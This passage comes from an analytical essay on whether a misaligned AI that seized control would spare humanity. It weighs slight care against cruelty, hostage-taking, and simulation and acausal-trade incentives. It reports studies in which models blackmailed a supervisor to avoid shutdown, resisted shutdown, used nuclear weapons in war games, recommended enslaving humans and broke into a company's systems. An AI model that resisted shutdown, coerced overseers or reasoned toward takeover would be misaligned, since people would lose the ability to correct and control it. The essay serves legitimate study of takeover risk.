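| Everyone now alive stays alive | House everyone, or scan their brains if it counts scans as living people | They survive, perhaps only as scans |
| People don't suffer | Prevent their pain, or kill them painlessly | They live well or die |
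| People get what they want | Grant requests, with or without safeguards | Anything from a good life to extinction |
| It does no harm to those already here | Leave them the Earth, or enough to live on | They live, without much help |
| Something like people exists | Make a version it prefers | Existing people die or change beyond recognition |

An AI that wants to do no harm to those already here has the simplest task, since it doesn't need to know what would make anyone happy. But it must notice harm it causes indirectly, such as through the heat from its factories. The last row is the one Soares considers moderately likely, and it would not help anyone now alive.

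### A preference or a rule

An AI that weighs people's lives against its other aims will sacrifice people whenever it stands to gain enough, so slight care gives them almost no protection during a fight for power. An AI with a firm rule against killing people wouldn't kill them no matter how much it stood to gain. The rule could also forbid rewiring them.

Vladimir Nesov, another contributor to the compiled debate, thinks it is misleading to describe kindness in terms of preferences. An AI that tries to satisfy preferences looks for every opportunity to intervene and improve things. Nesov's first approximation to kindness is strict non-intervention. The AI would treat people and their surroundings as a closed system, give that system some computing power to run on, and let it run indefinitely. Later refinements would specify which outside influences the AI could safely offer people without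 manipulating them. Nesov concedes that a closed world can still destroy itself, and that ours may be doing so by building AI.

An AI with a rule against killing might not count deaths from overheated oceans as killing if it didn't intend them. It might also build successors that lacked the rule. An AI that wanted people to survive would have a reason to check what its successors did to them, but an AI that only wanted to avoid killing people itself might not.

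An AI with a rule against harming people also seems unlikely to defeat humanity by force, since most ways of seizing the world involve harming somebody. An AI that had won through violence would either have no such rule or have one with large exceptions. The rule seems more likely in an AI that gained control without fighting.

### Ill will

If training can leave an AI with a faint wish for people to live, it might also leave it with a faint wish to hurt them. An AI in full control could easily act on either. A commenter on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* asked Christiano why, if a trillionth of the AI's preferences might be about protecting weaker beings, another trillionth shouldn't be about enjoying the suffering of its enemies or having arbitrary power over others. Christiano agreed that an AI might well care about people in ways that conflict with what they want. He had argued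 only that complete indifference was unlikely.

The argument from messy preferences applies equally to kindness and cruelty, since a mind with thousands of concerns has thousands of chances to acquire a cruel one. The argument from training applies mostly to kindness, because developers reward AIs for helping people and try to remove cruelty. Human writing contains plenty of both, but it usually presents cruelty as bad. In a footnote to their discussion of slight care, Yudkowsky and Soares remark that unless an AI were biased towards the things people speak fondly of, it would care about Hell about as much as Heaven. Some bias of this kind seems likely, but nobody knows whether it would be strong enough to prevent this.

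Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, worries less about an AI hating people than about it having aims that involve people because they were so prominent in its training. An AI rewarded for human approval might come to want approving humans, and the easiest way to get them might be to alter existing people. A reader who replied to him thinks that if a conquering AI's aims did involve humans in some way, the likely result would be crude simulated people saying "amazing work" all day long. In these examples, the original people end up dead or unrecognisable even though the AI doesn't hate them.

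Greenblatt thinks it is unlikely but possible that a misaligned AI would actively want to kill most people, or to do something to them that amounts to killing. He guesses that such motives add perhaps an 8% chance of many deaths and a 4% chance of extinction after a takeover. One of his reasons is that an AI that reflected on its aims would probably end up with aims less specific than a wish about the condition of the particular humans now alive.

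That reason can also count against slight care. If reflection tends to remove specific wishes about living humans, it may remove the kind ones along with the harmful ones, as Habryka expects. Greenblatt could answer that respect for existing beings is a broader idea than wanting eight billion particular people to approve of you, and might therefore last longer. This is reasonable, but it requires reflection to be selective in a way that happens to favour us.

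### Hostages and outcomes worse than death

Greenblatt also thinks ill will is unlikely because powerless people would be of little interest to anyone. Hostages are an exception, because someone else cares about them.

A misaligned AI might take people hostage to bargain with someone who cares about them. During a takeover, that could be a human government. Later, it could be a rival AI that cares slightly about people, and even slight care could make them surprisingly valuable as hostages. Suppose this rival owns half of the reachable universe and gives people's survival one millionth of its concern. It would be willing to give up as many as 10,000 galaxies to save them, while the hostage-taker would need only a tiny fraction of one galaxy to keep them alive. If the rival didn't care about people, no one would have a reason to take them hostage.

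Threatening an AI that never gives in gains nothing, so an AI known for always refusing might protect the people it cared about better than one that could be persuaded. Powerful AIs would also have reason to agree not to make such threats, since carrying them out destroys something one side values and gives the other nothing. But an AI might still make a threat to test whether a refusal was sincere, and then carry out the threat so that its next one would be believed.

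Threats could lead to outcomes worse than death because killing the hostages ends the threat, while someone who can keep hurting them, and hurt them more, can keep making demands. Greenblatt expects aims left over from an AI's training to have less terrible results. An AI with such aims could fill parts of the universe with things that are somewhat bad on balance, but this would probably be much less bad than deliberately maximised suffering.

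If a misaligned AI were both slightly caring and slightly cruel, its care could make the worst outcomes more likely by leading it to keep people alive, whom it might then mistreat. From a purely selfish point of view, the commenter who raised the subject with Christiano might rather have a misaligned AI kill everyone than act on its mixture of desires about humanity. The commenter also thinks that "a 50% chance of killing everyone" isn't alarming enough as a message, since people may assume that the other half is fine. Christiano doubts that misaligned AI accounts for most of the risk of suffering on an enormous scale, and isn't sure that it raises that risk at all. People with ordinary human motives have kept prisoners alive to torture them, and some such people may one day control powerful AIs that do exactly as they are told.

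## What the behaviour of present AI systems suggests

No AI has ever had the power to decide whether humanity lives. Researchers can only study AIs that people can still switch off and retrain, and the behaviour of these AIs gives at most hints about what one that had defeated humanity would do. Researchers have seen present models recommend enslaving humans, rank some nationalities' lives above others, blackmail a manager and use nuclear weapons in war games. Some of these results bear on whether an AI would care about people or wish them harm, and others on whether it would hurt them to get something else.

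### Models that recommend enslaving people

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o (trained the finished model a little further) on nothing but computer code with security holes. *Nature* published a later version of their study in January 2026. According to a Japanese press summary from Nature Asia, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time and gave misaligned answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time. The original model never gave misaligned answers to those questions. When the researchers asked the fine-tuned model for its philosophical thoughts, its answers included the view that AI should enslave humanity.

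Betley's team called this effect emergent misalignment. It is the closest thing to evidence of ill will in a present model, and it suggests that training can accidentally produce hostile talk about humanity. That fits the worry that an AI with many unintended concerns could acquire cruel ones as well as kind ones.

Later work makes the effect look much less uniform. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets and measured anti-human sentiment separately from seven other kinds of bad behaviour. They scored each change as a share of the largest increase possible:

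(new rate − old rate) / (1 − old rate)

A model that went from 10% anti-human answers to 55% would therefore score 0.5. Average scores across the datasets ranged from zero for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.46 for Ministral-3-14B. For 12 of the datasets, the team also trained models on the same prompts with harmless answers. These models hardly changed, so the bad answers in the training data seem to have caused the shift.

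However, when the team put eight questions from the original study to the models trained on insecure code, the average misalignment rate was 0.00. The kind of data that made GPT-4o talk about enslaving humanity had no such effect on these models, though it made them more discriminatory. The team ran each combination only once, and their method may barely have altered Qwen3.8-27B because of how that model is built.

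The measured rates also depend on the grader, which is usually another AI. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored the same answers in several ways and got misalignment rates from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned a model on unpopular aesthetic tastes, and then on toilet humour. In each case, about 5% of its coherent replies were misaligned, although the data contained nothing malicious. Some apparent hostility may therefore come from fine-tuning that weakens a model's safety training without giving it a hostile aim.

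The experiments in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also suggest that misalignment in present models is not a settled hatred of humanity, since a little more training can turn it on and off. A few well-behaved examples seemed to correct misaligned models almost at once, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. After the researchers removed that difference, they could repeatedly push models into misalignment and back.

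### How models rank lives

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for values more systematically. They drew up 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them. The larger models gave more consistent answers. The largest preferred A to B and B to C but C to A in fewer than 1% of the cases tested, so the researchers could place the outcomes on a single scale of value.

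Researchers had AI models choose between different numbers of lives in different countries, and used the choices to calculate how many lives in one country a model valued as much as one life in another. GPT-4o treated one life in Japan as worth roughly ten in the United States. It also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some people.

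These rankings are ugly, but they aren't signs of indifference, because an AI indifferent to human lives would have no reason to prefer saving ten people to saving one. For human survival, it matters more that GPT-4o gave some weight to every group of people than that the weights were unequal.

The way value grew with the number of lives matters too. The team found that a simple curve often fitted the answers very well:

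value of N lives = a × ln N + b

On this curve, each doubling of the number of people saved adds the same value, so saving two people instead of one counts for as much as saving eight billion instead of four billion. Suppose an AI valued galaxies on the same curve, with the same weight as people. It would then care about 270 times as much about having eight billion people alive instead of 8,000 as about having 20 billion galaxies instead of 19 billion. That AI would give up a great deal of the universe to keep people alive, unlike one with a fixed exchange rate between people and stars. But the curve only describes answers to short questions, and nobody has shown that any AI would make real choices this way.

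The study also found that larger models tended to give lower rankings to outcomes in which an AI gains power by force, which favours human survival after a takeover, though some capable models were exceptions. Larger models' rankings were also more alike, probably because their developers train them on much the same text. If several AIs from different companies shared control of the world, they might therefore all care about people or all not care.

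Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether rankings like these affect what models do. They repeated the preference test on seven newer models and again got consistent answers. Then they entered the models in writing and translation competitions. Each prompt promised that if the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome, such as saving the lives of people of a certain nationality. The model had ranked some of these outcomes high and others low.

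A model that cared about these outcomes should have worked harder for the ones it preferred. But when AI judges compared pairs of entries without seeing the promises, they chose the one written for the preferred outcome 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. The models could do better work, since the judges chose their entries 76.8% of the time when Zhou and Ackerman simply urged them to try hard. The work got worse when the sponsor was going to fund something plainly harmful, and the judges chose those entries only 40.5% of the time over entries written with no sponsor.

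So a model's work did not measurably change when it could save the lives the model had ranked highest, but it did change when the work served an objectionable cause. This looks more like a trained reluctance to help with harm than a wish for particular people to live. Such a reluctance might stop an AI from killing people, but it might not lead the AI to protect them from other threats.

We may still learn more from a model's choices than from its statements. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) reports that preferences inferred from models' choices under uncertainty predicted their later actions substantially better than their stated preferences did.

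### Blackmail, shutdown and nuclear war

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an experiment from Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*. Anthropic's model Claude 4 had access to fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and that he was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. *Narration-of-Thought* (Cooper and Velásquez, 2026) reports that some models resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time in simulations of this kind. *Agentic Misalignment* also included a deliberately artificial scenario in which a model could let a person die.

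Claude used blackmail here as a means to an end. Nothing suggests that it wanted to hurt the supervisor, and it would presumably have left him alone if he had posed no threat to it. Such behaviour counts against human survival mainly while an AI is still struggling for power.

Newer models behave better in these tests. Anthropic reports that training Claude on a small set of conversations in which it advises people about ethical dilemmas cut the rate of such misbehaviour to zero. In the tests, Claude faced the dilemma itself and could act on it rather than only give advice. This is roughly the reverse of emergent misalignment, since good conduct learned in one narrow setting spread to a different one. The result gives some support to Christiano's view that developers might produce kindness without knowing exactly how to specify it.

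Good results on a familiar test may not carry over to other situations. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* says that Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail after training on similar made-up scenarios. But in situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models. An AI that controlled the world would be in a situation very far from its training.

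Cooper and Velásquez found that tests of this kind no longer distinguish between better and worse ways of prompting newer models, so researchers need harder tests. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes new cases of models sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabelling data and coaching whistleblowers. These are real failures, but none is an attempt to injure anyone.

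Thorstad also examines a study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models resisted shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. When the researchers told the models to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later got rid of the resistance in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply.

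Thorstad points out that nobody would have come to significant harm in this experiment, whatever the models did. The experiment therefore can't show whether a model would resist shutdown if people's lives depended on its stopping. An AI that cared about people would have a reason to accept shutdown in that case that it wouldn't have when shutdown only kept it from finishing a maths problem.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini 3 Flash in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini deliberately chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because random accidents built into the game made its attacks more severe.

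GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most when the games had a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of the games without a deadline and in every game with one, where it often faced certain defeat unless it acted. This matches the argument that an AI is most dangerous to people while it might still lose. It is also a bad sign that none of the models ever made a concession, although they had eight kinds to choose from, ranging from a small one to complete surrender.

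During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the real computer systems of the AI company Hugging Face. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for the evaluation group METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded that the agents seemed mainly interested in how the test would score them. This looks more like indifference to Hugging Face than ill will towards it.

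### From a test to a conquered world

A model that uses nuclear weapons in a game may be acting out a story, with no wish to kill anyone. Models learn from vast amounts of fiction, and a crisis between two invented superpowers resembles the start of a thriller. The wording of a prompt can matter a great deal. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), several models refused to answer when researchers asked them directly about launching a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the researchers presented the decision as a move in an academic game. Gupta and colleagues also warn that researchers often can't separate apparent deception from role-play.

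Some researchers explain emergent misalignment in a similar way: the model has learned from its training text how a villain talks, and training on insecure code leads it to adopt that character. If so, its remarks about slavery are weak evidence about what it wants. They could still be a warning, because an AI with weapons that acted like a villain would kill people. But to run a slave society, an AI would have to keep acting that way for years, and these experiments give no reason to expect that.

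A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. It might blackmail a supervisor because it can tell that he is fictional, or behave well because it expects someone to read the results. Karnofsky expects a hostile AI to behave well until it can win, so good test results would be weaker evidence about an AI like that than about models that can't yet keep up such a pretence.

Researchers often design these experiments so that harming someone is the obvious way for the model to achieve its goal, so the results are a poor guide to how often models would do harm when they had better options. This objection applies less to Payne's study, because its models had many peaceful options and did not choose the most conciliatory ones.

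Even a perfectly realistic blackmail test would only show how an AI acts when people threaten it. An AI in full control would face a different choice, because it could spare everyone using perhaps a billionth of its resources. None of these experiments puts a model in that position, so they are better evidence about how an AI would act while fighting for power than about how it would treat people afterwards.

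The AI that took control might also have very different values from any model tested so far. If a little fine-tuning can change how a model talks about humanity, years of further training could change its successors much more, and those successors might then revise their own aims. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were more opposed to having their preferences changed, which might help preserve kind values but also cruel ones. This finding was again based on the models' stated choices between descriptions. Habryka and Greenblatt disagree about whether care for existing people would survive long reflection, and no experiment on a present model comes close to settling the question.

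### Findings that would be more informative

An AI that cared slightly about people might give their survival a weight of one part in a billion, which is too small for any experiment to measure directly. Zhou and Ackerman compared 8,400 pairs of entries and still couldn't rule out that a preferred outcome raised the success rate by three percentage points.

Researchers could test whether AI agents avoid harm when doing so takes almost no extra effort. For example, they could give an agent a long engineering job in which the quickest method would cut off a village's water supply, while a method that took one second longer would not. The instructions would not mention the village. If capable models reliably noticed the village and chose the slower method, even in unfamiliar situations where nobody seemed to be watching, that would be evidence against indifference and for human survival. If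 they noticed the village and cut off its water anyway, that would be evidence against survival.

Testing the model with larger rewards would show whether it valued the villagers at a fixed amount of reward. If it did, it might accept a one-second delay on a small job but refuse it when each second was worth a thousand times as much. A safer model would give up the same share of its reward however large the reward became.

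The clearest evidence of ill will would be a model that accepted a worse result for itself in order to hurt people. None of the experiments described here found this. The models that recommended enslaving humanity lost nothing by doing so, and the ones that used blackmail or nuclear weapons were trying to survive or win.

Developers could also check whether care for people lasts when one model helps to train the next. If it lasted for several generations without anyone correcting the models, that would suggest people are more likely to survive. If it faded a little each time, the final AI might have none left. Even a good result would be weaker evidence about an AI that people no longer controlled, because the tested models could still be retrained.

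## Whether simulations, aliens or other worlds could give an AI a reason to spare people

An AI that gives human lives no weight might still spare people if somebody else rewarded it, as a trapper who cares nothing for tigers may keep one alive because a zoo will buy it. After humanity's defeat, nobody on Earth would have anything to offer. The reward would have to come from someone running a simulation that the AI might be living in, from aliens it met later, or from civilisations so distant that it could never contact them. A patient AI with no rivals would lose so little by sparing people that even far-fetched possibilities like these might give it enough reason to do so.

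### From deterrence to reward

In 2007 Rolf Nelson suggested on an online forum that people could deter a hostile AI before it existed. If humanity built a friendly AI, that AI could simulate hostile ones at the moment they seized power. It would switch off those that attacked people and let the others have what they wanted. A hostile AI in the real world couldn't be sure it wasn't in one of these simulations, so it would have a reason not to attack people. Nelson's example was an AI that wanted only to finish a long calculation, a goal it could achieve equally well inside a simulation.

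The philosopher Adam Elga described a similar problem in 2004. Dr Evil, safe in a base on the Moon, is about to destroy the Earth when he learns that someone has made an exact duplicate of him, in a replica of the base, and will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders. Elga concluded that Dr Evil should surrender, since he can't tell whether he is the duplicate. In *Adam Elga on deterrence*, a 2007 post on his blog, Nelson notes that Elga was not entirely comfortable with this conclusion, and guesses that Elga wouldn't surrender in that position.

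Nelson thought his plan would need a lot of luck, though he didn't consider its chances negligible. The AI might destroy the world before it thought about simulations. Its designers might have built it to believe that its world was real, or its aims might concern only things outside any simulation.

Bostrom named the idea "anthropic capture" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which presents it as one possible way to control AI. Alexey Turchin's *Message to Any Future AI* argues that the AI reading it is probably in a simulation that tests its benevolence towards humans, and that this simulation may be inside others. An AI that escaped one simulation would still have a reason to behave.

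### Ten planets for one

David Matolcsi published a much more detailed version on the forum LessWrong in 2024. It works like this:

1. A civilisation much like ours builds a superintelligence that shares its values, and settles a large part of the universe.
2. It runs many simulations of societies that are about to build powerful AI. If computer simulations aren't convincing enough, it uses real planets under a false sky.
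3. When a misaligned AI takes over in one of them, the civilisation watches what it does. The AI must stop anyone from building another dangerous AI but otherwise leave people unharmed. It must then rewrite itself so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years.
4. The AI has to do this before it becomes clever enough to work out whether it is in a simulation.
5. If it complies, the civilisation reveals itself and gives the AI ten planets in the real universe. If it doesn't, the civilisation stops it, and the most it can expect is a server to run on.

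An AI that takes over the real world won't know that its world is real, so it faces a bet:

| | The AI is in the real world | The AI is in a simulation |
|---|---|---|
| It spares people | It loses one planet | It gains ten planets |
| It does not | It loses nothing | It gains nothing |

If p is the probability the AI gives to being in such a simulation, it should expect to gain by sparing people when:

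10p − (1 − p) > 0, or p > 1/11

So an AI that wants as many planets as possible should spare people if it thinks it has more than about a 9% chance of being in one of these simulations. With a reward of 100 planets, a 1% chance would be enough.

For some AIs, an even smaller chance of being in a simulation would be reason enough to spare people. Suppose an AI wants only to keep running, and leaving people the Earth lowers its chance of lasting survival in the real world by one in a million. In a simulation, sparing people raises its chance of lasting survival from 25% to 50%, the odds Matolcsi suggests for AIs of this kind. Sparing people is then the better choice if the chance of being in a simulation is above one in 250,000.

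After rewriting itself, the AI can settle the universe. As it spreads, it will probably become more confident that its world is real, since few simulators would bother to simulate whole galaxies. But by then its new code would keep it from harming people.

This route doesn't require the AI to follow an unusual decision theory. The AI is uncertain whether it is in a simulation and weighs what it might gain and lose. But the scheme depends on several large assumptions. The simulations must be good enough to fool the AI, and the AI must be able to bind its future self. It must also want something that extra planets would help it get, and take the possibility of a simulation seriously. Matolcsi accepts that the same reasoning should convince people that they are probably in a simulation, but he doubts that it should change how they live, and an AI could respond the same way.

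### Whether the AI would believe in the reward

Soares argued in 2022 that clever decision theory wouldn't get people anything from a misaligned AI. Some of his arguments concern simulations that people might run before releasing an AI. He expects the AI to recognise the real world because it contains far more computing power than any test, and because parts of it are very hard to fake, such as the response of the world's stock markets to the AI's trades. This is convincing for tests on present computers, but much less so for simulations run by a civilisation with billions of galaxies, which could also interfere with the AI's senses or even its thoughts.

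He also points out that people can't compensate an AI with resources it gave them. If it handed over half of the universe and they gave back 1% of the universe, it would have 51% instead of 100%. Matolcsi's scheme avoids this problem because the compensation comes from a world where people kept control.

A harder question is why anyone running a simulation would reward an AI for sparing people rather than for making gold obelisks or pursuing its own aims well. Matolcsi replies that the AI should consider who would simulate Earth at this moment in its history, and that the descendants of people like us are among the most obvious candidates.

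One critic of the proposal noted that an AI that had won could also run simulations, far more than people could, and let the young AIs inside do as they liked. However, these simulations don't affect an AI's choice if nothing in them depends on whether it spares people. It still has to compare its chance of winning ten planets with its chance of losing one.

Simulations run by a victorious AI would affect a young AI's choice only if the victorious AI rewarded ruthlessness. It could give planets to a ruthless copy of itself and lose almost nothing, since the copy would use them for the same purposes. This might persuade a young AI that thought only about its own prospects to be ruthless. But the rewards would add nothing for a young AI that cared about the total across all worlds, because the victorious AI would have put the planets to the same use anyway.

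### Whether people succeed often enough

A successful civilisation could run so many simulations that a young AI would almost certainly be in one. But it would have to pay every AI that behaved well, so large numbers of simulations don't remove the need for large payments. For an AI that cares about the total, sparing people is worthwhile only if:

chance that people succeed × share they pay > chance that they fail × share the AI gives up

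An AI that had to slow its industry down for a month would lose about one part in 60 billion of the reachable galaxies, so ten planets would be far too little to compensate it. If people succeed half the time, those who succeed would have to give slightly more than that share. They would have to give about one part in 600 million if people succeed 1% of the time, and about one part in 60,000 if people succeed one time in a million. Matolcsi recognises that delay may be the AI's main loss, but he thinks enough people would contribute to cover even a year of it. He estimates that a year's delay would lose the AI no more than one part in 100 million of its resources, after allowing for rival aliens.

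Soares thinks success may be much rarer than one in a million. His argument uses the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible result of a quantum event happens, each in its own branch of reality. Someone who puts humanity's chances at 20% may simply not know whether the problem is easy or hard. If it is hard, people may fail in almost every branch that starts from the present. Suppose success would take 75 lucky quantum events, each with even odds. The proportion of branches where people succeed is then:

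(1/2)⁷⁵ ≈ 1 in 4 × 10²²

Even if the successful branches gave up all 10²¹ to 10²³ stars within their reach, they could offer only about 0.025 to 2.5 stars for each failed branch, which is less than the AI would lose from a month's delay.

Matolcsi replies that the count shouldn't start from the present. The simulators could come from an Earth whose history diverged from ours 200 years ago, or from another species, if they had similar reasons to run the simulations. Soares agrees that going back several decades makes a big difference, because small quantum events can change who is born. He adds that civilisations less closely related to ours would have many more failed worlds to consider, and might care less about ours.

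Matolcsi also says that if the outcome were as fixed as Soares suggests, nobody should bother working on AI safety. Soares answers that he doesn't know whether his world is hopeless, and that his work matters if it isn't. That is a fair reason to do the work, but it also means he doesn't claim to know that success is so rare. A young AI that had just taken over wouldn't claim to know this either, unless it understood human history much better than we do.

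### Whether anyone would want to pay

Even a successful civilisation might prefer to use its planets for something else. Soares guesses that one large universe full of happy people is more than twice as good as two half-sized ones, so survivors would do better to keep all their resources in their own universe. Matolcsi thinks many people would find it obviously right to give up a few planets to save a whole Earth. Not everyone would have to agree, because a small minority could give up planets from its own share. Some might object to simulating an AI takeover if the people inside could suffer. Matolcsi would use actors or unconscious imitations where possible, and otherwise give the simulated people a good life afterwards.

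Matolcsi has promised to pay if he gets the chance, partly so that a future AI will read the promise. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on decision theory, doubts that such promises mean much, since nothing people do now can bind them after they are safe. He compares Matolcsi's promise to a child's vow to spend all his money on comics and toys when he grows up. Matolcsi answers that most adults would keep the vow if it covered only one hundred-millionth of their money. Dai replies that people who valued every galaxy equally would miss that share more than an adult today would miss the same share of their money.

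The promise can be useful even if it is uncertain. If the AI thought there was only a 50% chance that a civilisation would keep it, doubling the promised reward would make up for the doubt. But nobody could raise the reward enough if the chance were close to zero, and the civilisation would have to choose a suitable reward without hearing from the AI.

### Whether the AI would look first

An AI would do best if it could find out whether it was in a simulation before deciding whether to spare people. It could then spare them in a simulation to collect the reward, but keep the Earth for itself in the real world. Matolcsi therefore wants the simulators to reward only AIs that commit to sparing people without running tests first. An AI that started building much cleverer successors or colonising space too early would get no reward.

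This rule gives a cautious AI a reason not to investigate, but it may be hard to obey. A young AI could learn something decisive by accident, or believe that the simulators would miss a subtle test. It also has to find a way to bind its smarter successors, which is much the same problem that its developers failed to solve. Matolcsi would let it take as long as it needed to find one, and he expects it to want a solution anyway, so that its successors keep its aims.

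The reward, like an AI's slight care for people, would do little to protect them during the takeover. The simulators would give a smaller reward to an AI that had killed people, but Matolcsi accepts that an AI in a race with others might use weapons of mass destruction anyway.

### Whether anyone could reward unknown aims

In Soares's example, 1% of humanity's branches survive, 1% produce an AI that makes paperclips, another 1% produce one that makes gold obelisks, and so on. The survivors can't tell which AI killed the people in a given branch, so they don't know what to offer it.

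Whoever runs a simulation can see what the simulated AI wants, rather than guess, and give it planets to use as it likes. An AI in the real world only has to believe that AIs in general are rewarded this way. If there are 1,000 equally common kinds of misaligned AI, each kind wins a thousandth of the worlds where AI defeats humanity and receives a thousandth of the rewards, so the balance between rewards and losses stays the same.

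A deal would be harder to reach if those offering the planets found the AI's aims abhorrent. They wouldn't give ten planets to an AI that wanted to fill them with suffering, and the AI might foresee this. Matolcsi would look for a substitute. For example, an AI that loved hunting foxes might accept more planets, stocked with robot foxes that felt nothing. He concedes that for some AIs there may be no acceptable substitute, which would leave them no reason to cooperate.

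### Insurance between civilisations

An AI that was certain its world was real would have no reason to spare people in case it was in a simulation. Acausal trade, in which each side acts on a prediction of what the other will do, might still give it a reason. The AI would spare people because it predicted that a civilisation elsewhere would devote resources to the AI's aims only if the AI spared them. The civilisation would devote those resources because it had worked out, perhaps by simulating the AI, that the AI would keep its side of the trade.

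Greenblatt compares this to insurance. Before a civilisation builds powerful AI, it doesn't know whether it will keep control. Every civilisation in that position would benefit from an agreement that those who succeed will pay the AIs of those who fail. Suppose that only one civilisation in 1,000 succeeds, and that it pays a millionth of its resources. For each of the 999 failures, the payment is:

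1/1,000,000 × 1/999 ≈ 1/1,000,000,000

That is about 60 times what a patient AI would lose through a month's delay. But AIs might discount a reward in a distant world, and others would also offer rewards for their help. If this reduced the reward's value a thousandfold, it might be enough to keep people only as running brain scans.

Soares replies that civilisations with good prospects would look for better partners than us, just as nobody wants to share cancer insurance with a lifelong smoker who already has a huge throat tumour. Those willing to join us, he argues, would tend to fail for the same reasons we did. Greenblatt answers that the smoker should have bought his policy at the age of ten, and that all civilisations can still gain from a deal because nobody yet knows for certain which ones are the bad risks.

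Nobody has actually agreed to this insurance deal, and neither a civilisation that has already succeeded nor an AI that has already won still needs the insurance. To keep to the deal out of self-interest, each would have to follow something like updateless decision theory, which tells an agent to do what it would have wanted to commit to before learning which situation it was in. Dai, who originated the theory, no longer fully endorses it.

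Compassion would be enough to motivate the payers, but the AI has no such alternative motive. This route therefore depends on how the AI makes decisions and on whether it cares about what happens in worlds it will never see. An AI that wanted paperclips only in its own universe would have nothing to gain.

### Cooperation by resemblance

Evidential cooperation relies on evidential decision theory, under which an agent should choose the action that would be the best news about the world. If two very similar AIs face the same choice in distant galaxies, each can treat its own decision as evidence about the other's, although neither affects the other. This kind of cooperation doesn't require the parties to predict each other in detail.

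Suppose an AI and another agent can each give up 1 unit of what they want to provide 3 units of what the other wants. If the AI thinks the other agent is 80% likely to be generous if the AI is generous, and 30% likely otherwise, it expects to gain 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 units by being generous and lose 1, so it should be generous. If the 80% were only 50%, it would expect to gain 0.6 units, less than the 1 it gives up, so it should refuse. An AI that considered only what its actions caused would refuse in both cases.

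People could benefit if some of these distant agents wanted to protect weak species. An AI might then spare humanity because doing so would be evidence that such agents were promoting its own aims elsewhere. Soares stresses that an AI would do this only if it expected to get more of what it wanted, not out of a spirit of cooperation. He also thinks a coalition of kind aliens could create flourishing lives with far fewer resources in places where friendly AIs are already in charge. That argument is weaker for agents who want existing people to stay alive, since creating new people elsewhere wouldn't achieve that.

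Matolcsi hopes that our willingness to give up resources to save other civilisations is evidence that they would do the same, so that people who resolve to save others are partly saving themselves. Soares compares this to a small child who watches a fireman rescue someone, says he would do the same if he were big, and takes some of the credit. The comparison is a little unfair if the civilisations doing the saving are closely related to ours, because their decisions would resemble ours more than the fireman's resemble the child's, but it seems about right for distant aliens. The argument depends almost entirely on how strongly decisions in different civilisations are linked, which nobody has measured.

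### Aliens the AI might meet

Ordinary trade with aliens would be much simpler. An AI spreading through space might eventually meet a civilisation that would offer resources in exchange for living humans, out of compassion or curiosity. The AI would need no special decision theory, and it could receive the resources directly.

An AI might have to wait a long time to meet aliens. Matolcsi reasons that the nearest expanding aliens probably started at least 100 million light years away, because otherwise they would already have taken the Earth. If they and the AI set out from that distance at the same time, travelling at close to the speed of light, they would meet after about 50 million years. A patient AI could wait that long, but it would have to decide what to do with people at the start.

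Suppose the AI thinks there is a 1% chance of ever meeting aliens who would trade for living people. Sparing everyone would delay it by a month and lose it about a quarter of a galaxy, so the aliens would have to offer more than 25 galaxies to make this worthwhile. Storing brain scans and killing the originals would lose the AI far less, so a much smaller offer would justify it. Aliens who wanted to study humanity might be content with a few thousand specimens. The AI would therefore have a good reason to keep everyone alive only if it expected aliens to offer much more for people it had never killed. Some might, if they thought a person revived from a scan was a different person.

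Soares considers a sale to aliens more plausible than rescue by distant payers. He once objected that distant payers couldn't tell which failed civilisations had really existed and which only seemed plausible. He withdrew the objection while negotiating a bet with Matolcsi, because a powerful civilisation could watch for young species within its reach that were about to lose control of an AI, then pay the AI to spare them. Soares regards this as a sale to aliens, whether or not it involves a simulation.

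He concedes that some aliens might pay because they felt bound by an insurance agreement, and that they might try to give people what people wanted. But he expects many buyers to have their own purposes, and thinks the resulting future would more likely be strange than nice. Aliens who paid to rescue humanity might let people live as they chose, or might keep them in conditions that suited the aliens better. An AI that cared only about the price would have no reason to check how the buyers planned to treat people.

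## What a sudden takeover that spares people might look like

An AI that seized power and let people live would still have to decide how they lived, including how much land and energy to leave them and whether they could keep building computers.

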